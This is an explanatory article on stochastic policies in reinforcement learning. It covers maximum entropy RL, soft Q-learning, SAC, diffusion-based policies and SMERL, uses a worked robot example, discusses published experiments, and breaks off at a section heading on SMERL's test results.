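# Stochastic policies in reinforcement learning: exploration, adaptation, composition and robustness

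## What is a stochastic policy, and why want one when a deterministic policy can be optimal?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot or a game-playing program, learns by trial and error which actions earn reward. At each step the agent observes its state, takes an action, receives a number called the reward and moves to a new state. Its policy is its rule for choosing actions. A deterministic policy always picks the same action in a given state, while a stochastic policy samples from a probability distribution over actions. In the standard version of the problem, randomness cannot raise the agent's score above that of the best deterministic policy. Yet several widely used algorithms train stochastic policies, and some give the agent extra reward for being unpredictable.

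### Two doors and a dock

Suppose a robot is in a lobby with two doors that both lead to a charging dock. The dock is four steps away through the left door and five through the right. Each step gives a reward of −0.5, and reaching the dock adds 12. The states are the places where the robot can stand. In the lobby it has two actions, left and right, and inside a corridor it can only go forward. The dynamics are the probabilities with which actions lead from one state to the next. Here every move succeeds, but on a slippery floor some might fail. One run from lobby to dock is an episode, and the total reward over it is the return, which is 12 − 4 × 0.5 = 10 through the left door and 12 − 5 × 0.5 = 9.5 through the right. In longer tasks, researchers usually multiply a reward that lies t steps ahead by γ^t, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1, so that later rewards count for less.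 This task is short enough not to need discounting.

If the robot goes left with probability x, its average return is 9.5 + 0.5x, which is largest at x = 1. Flipping a coin at the doors would lower its average return by a quarter of a point per episode.

The same holds for any Markov decision process (MDP), a problem in which the next state depends only on the present state and action. Grand-Clément (2026), in *Robust Markov Decision Processes*, proves it as the "fundamental theorem of MDPs". With finitely many states and actions and discounted rewards, some deterministic policy that looks only at the current state is optimal from every starting state at once. The proof rests on the Bellman equation, which defines the value of a state as the most an agent can expect from it:

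V(s) = max over a of [ r(s,a) + γ E V(s′) ]

Here s′ is the next state, and E averages over the states the action may lead to. The bracket is the value of an action, written Q(s,a). Because γ shrinks the difference between any two candidate solutions, the equation has exactly one solution. A policy that mixes actions earns a weighted average of their values, which can't exceed the largest of them, so always taking the action with the highest value loses nothing. Using the whole history doesn't help either, since the policy still gets at most the maximum at each step. A stochastic policy can also be optimal, but only if it randomises among actions that tie for best. If both corridors had been four steps long, any split between the doors would have been optimal, but no better than always going left.

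*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) credits Blackwell with proving that when the set of actions is finite, some optimal policy is stationary, meaning that it applies the same rule at every step. His guarantee is slightly weaker for countably infinite sets, where for any margin, however small, some stationary policy comes within that margin of the best achievable return. A policy within a stated margin of the best is called near-optimal. Going right is near-optimal for a margin of half a point, and most of the argument for stochastic policies concerns near-optimal alternatives like this one.

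Deterministic policies have practical advantages too. In the university lecture *Maximum Entropy RL*, Poupart (2025) notes that there are fewer of them to search through and that practitioners prefer them. In Grand-Clément's health care example, a randomised policy could give two patients in the same condition different treatments because of a random number, and someone would have to explain the difference to the doctors.

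The case for randomness therefore has to come from outside the theorem's assumptions. The theorem assumes that nobody is trying to beat the agent. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2019) gives the example of rock-paper-scissors, where a player who always plays rock loses to anyone who notices. The theorem also assumes that the agent sees the whole state. When it does not, the only optimal policy may be stochastic (*Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). Rewards and dynamics are assumed to be fixed too, so a robot whose optimal policy is to go left will fail if someone blocks the left corridor with boxes. Finally, the theorem describes the optimal policy but not how an agent finds it. A robot that has only ever gone left has not learned what reward lies behind the right door.

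### The maximum entropy objective

Ordinary training gives the robot no reason to keep the right door in its repertoire. Maximum entropy reinforcement learning (MaxEnt RL) supplies one by adding a bonus for entropy, the standard measure of how spread out a probability distribution is:

H(π(·|s)) = − Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s)

Here π(a|s) is the probability that the policy takes action a in state s, and the sum runs over the actions. The entropy is zero when one action is certain, about 0.69 for a fair coin flip, and log n when n actions are equally likely. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with Deep Energy-Based Policies*, write the objective as the expected sum, over all steps of the episode, of reward plus weighted entropy:

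J(π) = Σ E[ r(s,a) + α H(π(·|s)) ]

The weight α, called the temperature, sets how much reward one unit of entropy is worth.

Under this objective the value of an action becomes the soft Q-function: the reward for the action, plus all later rewards and entropy bonuses. The entropy of the present choice stays out of it, Poupart notes, because the agent has already made that choice. In each state the best distribution maximises

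Σ π(a|s) Q(s,a) + α H(π(·|s))

Without the entropy term this expression is linear in the probabilities, and the maximum sits at a corner, on a single action. The entropy term curves it and moves the maximum inside. Poupart finds the place by differentiating. The derivative with respect to π(a|s) is Q(s,a) − α(log π(a|s) + 1), and at the maximum it has to be equal for all actions, since otherwise shifting a little probability from one to another would help. It follows that log π(a|s) is Q(s,a)/α plus a constant, or

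π(a|s) = exp(Q(s,a)/α) / Σ exp(Q(s,b)/α)

with the sum running over all actions b. Each action gets probability in proportion to exp(Q/α). Putting this policy back into the expression cancels the entropy against part of the average and leaves the soft value of the state, a "log-sum-exp":

V(s) = α log Σ exp(Q(s,a)/α)

The soft Bellman equation then links each state to the next:

Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ E V(s′)

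The soft Bellman equation is the ordinary Bellman equation with a smoothed maximum in place of the hard one. Haarnoja and Tang's paper proves that alternately updating Q and V over all states converges to the optimal soft values. For continuous actions, such as the torque on a joint, an integral over actions replaces the sum.

For the robot the soft action values are still 10 and 9.5, because the corridors offer no choices and so no entropy. What it does at the doors depends on the temperature:

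| Temperature | Probability of left | Probability of right | Average return | Soft value of the lobby |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.993 | 0.007 | 9.997 | 10.001 |
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.38 | 9.81 | 10.47 |
| 10 | 0.51 | 0.49 | 9.76 | 16.68 |

Zhang, Chang and Gao note in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* that the policy becomes the ordinary greedy one as the temperature goes to zero, and uniform as it goes to infinity. The policy depends only on the gaps between values relative to the temperature. If every reward were ten times larger, the robot at temperature 1 would behave as it now does at 0.1, but the ordinary optimal policy would not change. *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications* (2018) reports that a badly chosen temperature can drastically degrade performance, and describes a method that adjusts it automatically during training.

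Acting at random lowers the robot's score. At temperature 1 it loses only 0.19 points per episode, but an agent that faced fifty such choices in a row would lose more than nine. Perhaps for this reason, many MaxEnt papers train a stochastic policy and then test its deterministic counterpart. Eysenbach and Levine found this troubling in 2019, since it suggests that the stochastic policy was never the real goal. The practice also makes experiments harder to interpret, because an advantage that remains when the experimenter switches the randomness off comes from training with entropy rather than from acting at random.

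The entropy term also simplifies the optimisation problem. *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning* (Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy by how often it visits each state-action pair. Expected return is linear in these visit frequencies, so many policies can tie for the optimum. Discounted policy entropy is strictly concave in them, so adding it produces a convex optimisation problem with a single best set of frequencies. Eysenbach and Levine fairly object that arguments from easier optimisation do not show why solving "the wrong but smooth problem" should give a good answer to the original.

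### Why this is not the same as adding noise

The older way to make an agent explore is to add the same amount of randomness to a deterministic policy in every state, for instance by substituting a random action one time in ten. Suppose a robot must cross a ledge of twenty steps, and at each step going forward is worth six points more than stepping sideways. If it picks randomly between the two moves one time in ten, it makes the wrong move on 5% of steps and crosses without a misstep 36% of the time. A MaxEnt policy at temperature 1 makes the wrong move on 0.25% of steps and crosses without a misstep 95% of the time, yet at the two doors it still goes right on 38% of its visits. As Eysenbach and Levine describe, the policy's entropy is high in states where many actions lead to similar rewards and low where one action is much better than the rest.

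The amount of protection depends on the temperature. At temperature 10, the robot on the ledge would make a mistake on 35% of steps and almost certainly fall. Every action keeps a nonzero probability, so a task that penalizes every mistake calls for a low temperature or for removing the randomness at the end. In experiments on a range of control problems, *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) found that the entropy term can push training toward worse policies on tasks that need precise, low-entropy ones.

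Unlike noise, MaxEnt RL also takes account of the entropy of later choices. Suppose the right door leads to three passages instead of one, all of the same length, so that each still gives a return of 9.5. The entropy of choosing among them raises the soft value of going right to 9.5 + log 3, about 10.6. At temperature 1, the robot now goes right 65% of the time, although the single best route is still on the left. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues contrast this with Boltzmann exploration, an older method that also gives better actions higher probability but considers entropy only at the current step. At the same temperature, a robot using Boltzmann exploration with the ordinary values of 10 and 9.5 would go left 62% of the time, however many passages were behind the right door.

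MaxEnt RL therefore spreads probability over whole routes. In the example, the left route gets probability 0.35 and each of the three right-hand routes 0.22, in proportion to the exponential of their returns. *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018) gives a related example without rewards, in which the policy that maximises the entropy of the whole process chooses its first action with probabilities 2/3 and 1/3 rather than 1/2 each. The same split maximises entropy whenever one action leads to two paths and the other to one, because only that split makes all three paths equally likely.

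The entropy bonus does not depend on whether the three passages differ in any useful way. Three passages that all run through the same fire door would earn the same bonus as three that share nothing, even though locking that door would block all of them.

### Four things called randomness

Writers on the subject often run together four properties that can occur separately.

Taking random actions is the least demanding condition, because any agent that samples its actions meets it, including one that adds noise to a deterministic policy. Such an agent may always take the left corridor, with small variations in its movement, and never open the right door.

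A policy with high entropy spreads its probability widely over the actions in a given state, but this does not guarantee several distinct ways of acting. For continuous actions, most algorithms use a Gaussian, which has a single peak. If a pillar stands straight ahead and the good moves are to veer left or right, a Gaussian can settle on one side or widen to cover both, which puts much of its probability on hitting the pillar. A multimodal policy, which gives high probability to several clearly different actions in one state, needs a more flexible distribution. The formula exp(Q/α) can have as many peaks as Q does, but the network trained to imitate it may produce only one. Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues raised this objection to earlier MaxEnt methods in 2017, and *Learning Intractable Multimodal Policies with Reparameterization and Diversity Regularization* (2025) still describes most leading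 algorithms for continuous control as deterministic or single-peaked.

State entropy measures how evenly the agent's visits are spread over the states. Another Stanford lecture, *Hierarchical RL and Skill Discovery*, warns that an agent can take very different actions and still land in similar states. A robot that flips a coin to step left or right has the highest possible policy entropy, but after a hundred steps it is typically only about ten steps from where it started. A robot that follows a fixed loop through every tile of a floor has no policy entropy and covers the whole floor evenly. Wide coverage often does require randomness, though. *SEMDICE* (2025) gives an example with three states, in which always taking the same action at the middle state cuts the agent off from one of the other two, and which one depends on the action. A policy without memory can therefore keep visiting all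 three only by randomising at the middle state.

The last property belongs to a collection of policies. An agent can store several policies, each perhaps deterministic, and pick one at the start of an episode. Usually a single network holds them all and takes an extra input, z, that stays fixed until the episode ends; this is called a latent-conditioned policy. In *Diversity is All You Need*, Eysenbach, Gupta and colleagues (2018) trained simulated robots this way without any task reward and obtained distinct skills such as walking and jumping. According to the Stanford lecture, the advantage over an ordinary MaxEnt policy is control, in that behaviour should vary little for a given z and a lot between values of z. If somebody blocks the left corridor, a robot with a stored set can switch to the policy that goes right. A robot that relies on sampling has to wait until it happens to go right,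 which takes 2.6 episodes on average at temperature 1 and about 150 at temperature 0.1.

### The algorithms and the claims

Four algorithms recur in the experiments, and they differ in where their randomness comes from. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced soft actor-critic (SAC), the standard MaxEnt method for continuous actions. One network estimates the soft Q-function, another learns a stochastic policy, usually Gaussian, that approximates exp(Q/α), and both learn from stored past experience. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) also trains a stochastic policy, but it limits how far each update can move the policy and needs fresh experience for nearly every update. PPO's training loss often includes an entropy term, which keeps the current distribution from collapsing but doesn't count future entropy as part of the return. Deep deterministic policy gradient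 (DDPG) learns a deterministic policy that picks the action with the highest estimated Q-value, and explores by adding noise to that action. Twin delayed DDPG (TD3) is a more stable successor that trains two Q-networks and uses the lower of their estimates. DDPG and TD3 are therefore natural baselines for testing whether SAC's entropy bonus helps, although better results for SAC than for DDPG are weak evidence by themselves, because the two algorithms differ in more than their randomness.

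The entropy bonus is meant to make an agent "learn all of the ways of performing the task" (Haarnoja, Tang and colleagues, 2017). *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (Eysenbach and Levine, 2021) illustrates this with a robot that pushes a puck to a goal. Ordinary training produced a policy that used one route, and an obstacle placed across it stopped the puck almost every time. The MaxEnt policy used many routes and often got the puck around the obstacle.

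This hope leads to four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true. The exploration claim is that an agent rewarded for entropy finds good behaviour sooner, or more reliably, than an agent that adds noise to a deterministic policy. The adaptation claim is that an agent that already knows several near-optimal ways to do a task needs less new experience when conditions change. The composition claim is that separately learned policies can be combined to perform a task that none of the agents trained on. The robustness claim is that a stochastic policy loses less of its return under a perturbation, which is a change to the observations, actions, dynamics or reward that was absent in training.

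## Do entropy-seeking policies explore better than deterministic ones with added noise?

An agent that adds noise to a deterministic policy usually draws new noise at each step, and most of it cancels out. Suppose a robot crosses an open floor toward a dock on its left, while a better dock that it has never seen lies far to its right. If each step adds an independent random sideways push with a standard deviation of 0.3, the robot typically drifts only about 7 units in 500 steps, because the drift grows with the square root of the number of pushes. A steady push of 0.3 in one direction would move it 150 units. In practice the robot strays even less than 7 units, because the deterministic policy keeps steering it back. It therefore collects most of its data near its usual path and learns almost nothing about the right side of the room.

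By contrast, a policy that follows the soft Q-function with temperature 1 sends the robot right at the two doors on 38% of its visits, however long the corridor is, because one choice settles the rest of the route. This probability changes with experience. It falls to 0.25% if a few trips show that the right-hand route is worth 4 instead of 9.5, and rises to 88% if they show that the route is worth 12.

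Sampling actions in proportion to exp(Q/α) explores well only when the value estimates are roughly right. The formula doesn't include how often the agent has tried each action, so the agent rarely chooses an action whose value it has underestimated, even if the estimate comes from a single trial. And if the agent gets no reward until it reaches a distant goal, the estimates hardly differ at first, so it acts almost at random.

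### Soft Q-learning

With two doors, computing the policy takes only two exponentials. For the joint torques of a walking robot, nobody can compute the integral in the soft value exactly, and there is no simple way to sample an action from exp(Q/α). Soft Q-learning, which Haarnoja and colleagues introduced in 2017, trains two networks to deal with these problems.

The critic network estimates Q. For each stored step of experience, the algorithm computes a target, r + γV(s′), and adjusts the critic to reduce the squared difference between the target and its current estimate. It approximates the soft value V(s′) from a sample of actions a′ drawn from some distribution q:

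V(s′) = α log E[ exp(Q(s′,a′)/α) / q(a′) ]

Dividing by q(a′) corrects for q sampling some actions more often than others. A uniform q is simplest but scales poorly to actions with many dimensions, so the current policy is a better choice. The algorithm computes the targets with an older copy of the critic, because targets that shift at every update can destabilise training.

The sampling network chooses the actions. It takes the state and a random vector and outputs one action, so different random vectors give different actions. Its training method is Stein variational gradient descent, which moves a cloud of points until the cloud matches a target distribution. For each action a that the network produces, the method computes a direction in which to move it:

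Δ(a) = average over sampled a′ of [ κ(a′,a) ∇Q(s,a′) + α ∇κ(a′,a) ]

Both gradients are with respect to a′, and κ measures the similarity between two actions, equalling 1 when they are identical and shrinking with distance. The first term moves the action uphill on Q, using the slopes at nearby samples. The second term pushes it away from its neighbours, more strongly at higher temperatures. Together they concentrate the actions around the high peaks of Q while keeping them from collapsing to a single point. The algorithm then adjusts the network to move its outputs in these directions.

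Without the repulsion, the sampler would learn to output only a single best action. Haarnoja and colleagues point out that the method would then differ from DDPG, the deterministic algorithm with added noise, mainly in its soft critic. This is partly why they chose DDPG as their baseline.

SAC replaces the sampling network with a Gaussian, which is much simpler but loses the second peak. It fits the Gaussian by minimising the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the target distribution p:

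D(π‖p) = E[ log π(a) − log p(a) ], with a drawn from π

Because the divergence averages over the policy's own actions, it is large when the policy often takes actions that p makes very unlikely, and much less sensitive to good actions that the policy never takes. For the robot with a pillar straight ahead, the target might have two equal peaks six units apart, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A Gaussian that covers one peak has a divergence of log 2, about 0.69. The best Gaussian centred between the peaks has a divergence of about 5.1, so training settles on one side.

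The Gaussian policy tends to abandon the lower of two peaks, even when the difference is slight. Dong, Cheng and Zhang (2025) argue in *Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning with Diffusion Policy* that this defeats the purpose of exploring, because early estimates are unreliable and the abandoned option may be the better one.

### The 2017 experiments

Haarnoja and colleagues first tested whether their algorithm, soft Q-learning, could represent several options. A point on a plane started in the middle of four equally good goals. After training with soft Q-learning, it reached all four over repeated attempts, while after training with DDPG it always went to the same arbitrary goal.

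They then built two tasks in which the agent has to keep trying both options long enough to find out which is better. In one, a simulated swimming snake earned reward for speed either forward or backward, plus a large extra reward for reaching a finish line far ahead. All the soft Q-learning runs ended up swimming forward. DDPG often committed to a direction before reaching the finish line, and 20% of its runs settled on swimming backward.

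In the other task, a four-legged robot had to get through a maze with two passages that looked alike from the entrance, but a barrier blocked the upper one. Reward depended on closeness to the target, so a robot that went up could get fairly close and then get stuck. Every soft Q-learning run found the open lower passage, but only 60% of the DDPG runs did.

Both algorithms in these experiments also received Ornstein–Uhlenbeck noise, in which each step keeps 85% of the previous push and adds a new one, so the pushes point the same way for several steps. On the open floor, this noise would carry the robot about 44 units in 500 steps, compared with 7 for independent noise. Correlated noise alone was evidently not enough to make DDPG reliable.

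The results are still modest evidence that seeking entropy improves exploration. The researchers designed the tasks so that tracking several options would help, and each percentage comes from a few runs. Soft Q-learning also differed from DDPG in its critic and its sampler, and no experiment varied them separately. The paper's remaining experiment, in which a quadruped trained to run in any direction later learned specific tasks, concerns adaptation more than exploration.

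### A smoother landscape

Entropy might help for a reason that has little to do with trying more options. Training a policy directly means adjusting its parameters to maximise the return. In *Understanding the Impact of Entropy on Policy Optimization*, Ahmed, Le Roux and colleagues (2018) reason that entropy can help only by making the estimated gradient less noisy or by changing the shape of the function being maximised.

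Suppose that the return, as a function of steering angle, has a low bump at −1 and a higher one at +1, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. An algorithm that starts near the low bump climbs it and stops. Adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to the angle blurs the curve of average return, so that each bump has a standard deviation of √(0.25 + σ²). Once that reaches 1, at σ of about 0.87, the two bumps merge into one hill, and the algorithm can climb toward the higher side. Reducing the noise afterwards restores the original curve, with the algorithm now on the higher bump.

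Ahmed and colleagues tested an entropy bonus on a five-by-five grid with a good reward in one corner and a worse one in another. They knew the dynamics and could compute the exact gradient, so the agent didn't have to discover anything by sampling. Without the bonus, about 25% of random starting points still led to the worse corner. When they added the bonus and gradually reduced it, none did. In the objective, the two solutions lay in flat regions separated by a sharp valley, and the bonus opened a path between them. This is strong evidence that entropy can help without improving the data the agent collects. *Beyond Exact Gradients* (2021) later moved closer to ordinary training by analysing how entropy-regularised policy gradients converge when the gradients are only estimates.

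The team's other experiments used simulated walking and running robots with Gaussian policies of a fixed width, and scored each policy with its noise switched off. On two of the robots, Hopper and Walker, the wide policies learned faster and ended with average rewards 2 to 8 times those of a policy with standard deviation 0.1. The best learning rate was ten times larger at standard deviation 1 than at 0.1, which fits a smoother landscape. On a third robot, HalfCheetah, all widths ended at a similar reward, and the landscape hardly changed with the noise. The team cautions that, with five runs per setting, only the broad trend is reliable.

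The noise in these robot experiments had the same size in every state, and the policy had a single peak. This is very close to a deterministic policy with added noise, so any benefit from smoothing on Hopper and Walker did not require an entropy-seeking agent. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) points out that if a Gaussian policy has separate parameters for its mean and spread, an entropy bonus in a given state widens the spread but has no direct effect on the mean, so only the reward can guide the mean. How much the bonus helps then depends on how the policy is initialized and on the task's dynamics.

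Smoothing explains the maze results less well. Both algorithms received the same added noise, yet only DDPG got stuck, and the robot could not know which passage was open without going to look. On the grid, the slope already contained the information needed, so the only difficulty was the landscape. The two explanations probably apply to different tasks, and we can't tell which one applies from a final score alone.

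### Diffusion and flow policies

If SAC's problem is that its action distribution has a single peak, a more flexible distribution should help. Since 2025, several groups have tried two kinds of generative model that are better known for producing images. A diffusion policy starts with a random vector and removes noise from it in small learned steps to produce an action. A flow policy moves a random vector along a learned velocity field to produce an action. Both can turn different random vectors into very different actions.

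Diffusion and flow models are hard to use in MaxEnt RL. They normally learn from examples of the distribution they should reproduce, but here the agent has only a Q-function. The soft critic also requires the probability of each action, which is hard to compute because many noise paths can lead to the same action. *Entropy Regularization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Taricco, 2026) describes entropy as often computationally demanding or unavailable for diffusion policies and more tractable for flows.

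Dong and colleagues make up for the lack of examples by drawing candidate actions and weighting each in proportion to exp(Q/α), and they approximate the probability by numerical integration. *DIME* (Celik, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead maximises a lower bound on the entropy that is easier to compute. *Diffusion-Augmented Markov Decision Processes for Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (Sanokowski, Patil and Khadiv, 2025) treats every denoising step as a separate decision with its own entropy-like reward. *Boosting Maximum Entropy Reinforcement Learning via One-Step Flow Matching* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a flow policy, FLAME, that can produce an action in a single step. One step is too coarse for estimating the probability, so one version of FLAME uses five smaller steps during training, which cuts the error to about a fifth.

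Li and colleagues repeated the four-goal test and separated the effects of the entropy bonus and a flexible policy distribution, which the 2017 comparison had mixed. SAC, which has the entropy bonus but a Gaussian policy, went to only one goal, as did generative policies without entropy regulation, including FLAME with its entropy term removed. Only the full FLAME versions covered all four goals. Sanokowski and colleagues found the same pattern in a task with two equally good actions in every state. A Gaussian MaxEnt policy and a diffusion policy without entropy each kept to one action, while their own three methods used both. A flexible distribution can have several peaks, but the policies in these tests kept more than one only when they were also trained with an entropy term.

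The missing peak lowered the Gaussian's success rate on PushT, a manipulation task in which a robot pushes a T-shaped block into a target position and can turn it clockwise or counter-clockwise. Over ordinary starting positions, Sanokowski and colleagues' diffusion policy succeeded 98.3% of the time and the Gaussian 84.5%. They then varied the block's starting angle around the point where the better direction of rotation changes. The diffusion policy still succeeded more than 99% of the time and used both directions, while the Gaussian succeeded at most 1.4% of the time. This second result comes from a single training run, but a Gaussian could be expected to fail near that angle, because it has to pass from one strategy to the other through the useless actions between them.

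Celik and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of policy distributions on harder-to-control bodies by changing only the policy and its update in their algorithm. The diffusion version, DIME, reached a higher return than the Gaussian version on a running humanoid and learned much faster on a running dog with many joints. They attribute the gain to better exploration but did not measure where the agents went. DIME also outperformed the best Gaussian-based algorithms on 10 of 13 tasks.

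The discussion so far is about which stochastic policy is best. Li and colleagues' results for TD3 and SAC are more useful for the older question of how entropy-seeking policies compare with deterministic ones with added noise. The tasks are standard ones from the physics simulator MuJoCo, in which simulated bodies walk, swim, balance or reach. The table gives average returns over five runs.

| Task | TD3 (deterministic plus noise) | SAC (entropy bonus, Gaussian) |
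|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 7,942 | 11,380 |
| Ant | 3,734 | 4,615 |
| Walker2d | 2,477 | 3,892 |
| Hopper | 1,934 | 2,525 |
| Swimmer | 72 | 105 |
| Inverted pendulum | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Inverted double pendulum | 9,360 | 9,023 |
| Humanoid | 5,824 | 4,623 |
| Pusher | −26.2 | −30.5 |
| Reacher | −3.6 | −67.3 |

SAC is ahead on five tasks and TD3 on four. On Walker2d and Hopper, SAC's scores varied so much between runs that its lead is weak evidence of an advantage. SAC scored so far below most other methods on Reacher that bad tuning seems a more likely cause than entropy. FLAME, which uses a flow policy instead of a Gaussian, scored 6,987 on Humanoid, higher than both SAC and TD3. But most of these tasks reward progress at every step and have no hidden better option, so they test exploration much less than the maze did.

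Two ablations test the effect of the entropy term by comparing the same kind of diffusion policy with and without it. When Dong and colleagues removed entropy from the Q-function, returns fell and varied more between runs. Sanokowski and colleagues ran the comparison on twelve control tasks, using PPO-style training. Including the term, with a fixed temperature above zero, clearly helped on two tasks, including a pole swing-up with sparse reward, and raised the overall score slightly. They note that a fixed temperature can't suit every task.

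### Keeping to one choice

Even a policy with two peaks can explore poorly if it chooses again at every step. Suppose the robot starts ten steps from the pillar and must be at least four steps to one side when it arrives. It gets past only 34% of the time if it flips a coin between left and right at each step, but always gets past if it flips once and keeps to the result.

A soft Q-function partly solves this, because the values change as the agent moves. In the 2017 four-goal task, the Q-function had two peaks at a point between two goals but only one at a point closer to a single goal. Once the agent had gone some way toward a goal, the values favored continuing toward it. This fails when nearby positions have almost equal values, as they do early in training or at a high temperature.

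A latent-conditioned policy avoids the problem by fixing the choice for the whole episode. A less drastic remedy is action chunking, in which the policy picks several actions at once and the agent carries them all out before choosing again. Sanokowski and colleagues tried chunks of four actions on StackCube, where a robot arm may stack two cubes in either order. They multiplied each policy's success rate by the entropy, in bits, of the split between the two orders from the same starting position. A policy that always succeeded and used both orders equally often would score 1. Under one sampling method, the algorithm scored 0.188 with chunking and 0.096 without it. Chunking also cut the computing time per action to about a quarter. But both scores are far below 1, so from most starting positions the arm still used one order much more often than the other. The scores were also measured on fully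 trained policies, and a policy that ends up with more variety need not have found its solutions any sooner.

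## How does keeping several solutions help an agent adapt when conditions change?

Keeping several solutions may help an agent more after training than during it. For example, if a robot remembers two routes to its goal and boxes block one, it can switch to the other without exploring again.

An agent that has kept several solutions can adapt in two ways. It can fine-tune, which means continuing to train from a policy that already does many things. Or it can leave its networks unchanged, try several stored policies and keep the one that works. Fine-tuning can produce behaviour the agent has never shown, but it takes many episodes. Choosing from a stored set may take only five or ten episodes, but it limits the agent to the policies it has stored.

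### Fine-tuning a broad policy

Haarnoja and colleagues tested fine-tuning in 2017 with a simulated four-legged robot and soft Q-learning, their MaxEnt algorithm. During pretraining, the robot was in an empty space and earned a reward equal to its speed in any direction. It learned to run quickly in a random direction each time. The team then put the robot in a wide hallway, a narrow hallway and a U-shaped maze. In the hallways, the reward stayed the same, but walls blocked sideways movement. The maze required a curved run, and the reward rose close to the target.

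Over ten training runs with different random seeds, the pretrained MaxEnt policy learned the new tasks faster than DDPG starting from a randomly initialized network. DDPG with the same pretraining started badly. During pretraining, running in any single direction had earned the full reward, so its deterministic policy had settled on an arbitrary one. If that direction was north and the hallway ran east, the robot ran into a wall, and small noise on the joints rarely makes a robot that gallops north gallop east instead.

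Suppose any heading within 20 degrees of the right one is good enough to learn from. A policy that picks its heading at random gets such a heading in 11% of episodes, so every training run soon has some useful data. A policy stuck on one arbitrary heading does equally well on average, but its heading is good enough either in every episode or in none, so 89% of the runs that start from it get no useful data.

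The temperature affected how many directions the pretrained robot ran in. At lower temperatures it ran faster and covered more ground, but at 0.01, the lowest the team tried in pretraining, its paths bunched together in fewer directions. For the hallways and the maze, the team pretrained at 0.1. It then cut the temperature to 0.001 within the first 20 of 200 rounds of fine-tuning and reduced the sampling network's random inputs to a single fixed one, which made the finished policy almost deterministic. The earlier randomness had kept many directions available until the robot learned which one the new task required.

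The experiment suited MaxEnt training unusually well. All directions earned exactly the same reward in pretraining, so even a small entropy bonus could keep them all. Some of them were then necessary for each new task. The comparison also varied both the algorithm and the starting point.

The entropy bonus may not preserve alternatives that are worse than the best solution. *Diversity for Contingency* (Rietz and Stork, 2023) trained SAC on a navigation task with a direct path down the middle and longer paths around it. The agent varied its steering a little but always took the middle path. A Gaussian policy has only one peak, so it can't favor two separate directions at once, but Rietz and Stork consider the greater length of the other paths the more important reason. MaxEnt route probabilities are consistent with their explanation, since at temperature 1 an agent takes the best route 148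 times for each time it takes a route whose return is five points lower. A higher temperature would make the agent take the longer paths more often, but it would also cause more missteps on any ledge along the way.

### SMERL: storing the alternatives on purpose

*One Solution is Not All You Need* (Kumar et al., 2020) proposes storing alternative solutions explicitly. Its method, structured maximum entropy reinforcement learning (SMERL), uses SAC to train a latent-conditioned policy, which takes an extra input z. At the start of each training episode, the algorithm draws z at random from a small set, such as the numbers 1 to 5.

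Nothing so far stops the network from ignoring z and behaving the same way every time. SMERL therefore trains another network, the discriminator, to guess z from a single state of the episode. The policy earns a diversity reward for making the guess easy:

d(s) = log q(z|s) − log p(z)

Here q(z|s) is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the true z, and p(z) is the probability of guessing z correctly without seeing the state, which is 1/5 for five policies. In the lobby, where every route starts, the discriminator can do no better than chance, so the reward is zero. In a corridor that only one policy uses, q(z|s) is 1 and the reward is log 5, about 1.6. If the robot enters a corridor that another policy uses, q(z|s) might be 0.02, which gives a reward of −2.3. The average reward is a lower bound on the mutual information between z and the state, which measures how much the state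 reveals about z.

The same reward drives *Diversity is All You Need* (DIAYN), whose agents learned distinct skills without any task. By itself it would soon lead the robot away from the dock, because a robot that lies down in its own corner of the lobby is very easy to identify. SMERL prevents this by paying the diversity reward only when the policy's return is close to the best achievable:

reward = r(s,a) + c · d(s) if R ≥ R* − ε, and r(s,a) otherwise

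R is the return of the episode, R* is the best achievable return, ε is the margin and c is the weight on diversity. For their simulated robots, Kumar and colleagues set c to 10 and ε to a tenth of R*. At the two doors, R* is 10, so any return of at least 9 is good enough. Going right earns 9.5, so it qualifies. A third door with a return of 8 would not qualify, and no value of z would specialise in it. Within the margin, small differences in return hardly matter, because a policy gains about 16 points from a single step in a corridor that no other policy uses and loses only half a point by taking the detour.

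Once conditions change, the agent does no more training. It runs each stored policy for one episode and keeps the one with the highest return. Kumar and colleagues removed the remaining randomness at this stage by always taking the mean of the policy's action distribution, and they report that this did not reduce the performance of any of the SAC-based methods. Their results are therefore evidence for storing several behaviours, but provide little evidence about the effect of acting at random.

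### Which changes the stored set covers

SMERL's theoretical guarantee holds for a robust set of changed tasks that meet two conditions. The best policy for the changed task must have been near-optimal in training, with a return no more than ε below R*. It must also produce the same trajectories, with the same probabilities, before and after the change.

Boxes in the left corridor meet both conditions, because going right is now best, it earned 9.5 in training, and the trip through the right-hand corridor is unchanged. Kumar and colleagues prove that the best policy for any change in the robust set is near-optimal in the original task, and that every near-optimal deterministic policy is best for some change in the set. An agent that had learned all of these policies could therefore respond optimally to any change in the set without having practised for it.

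The remaining step is to show that SMERL's objective finds all the near-optimal policies. The proof assumes that there are at least as many values of z as near-optimal policies, which is a strong assumption. A route with ten forks, each with two equally good branches, has 1,024 deterministic policies, but the experiments used five or six values of z.

The robust set excludes most wear and damage. After a leg breaks, the best gait may be a limp that would have scored badly on a healthy robot, which violates the first condition. If the robot becomes heavier or the floor slippery, every policy moves the robot differently than before, which violates the second. Kumar and colleagues expect both conditions to hold when a change is local, such as a few new obstacles, and another good path remains. They write that SMERL will not be robust where the conditions fail.

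### How SMERL did in tests

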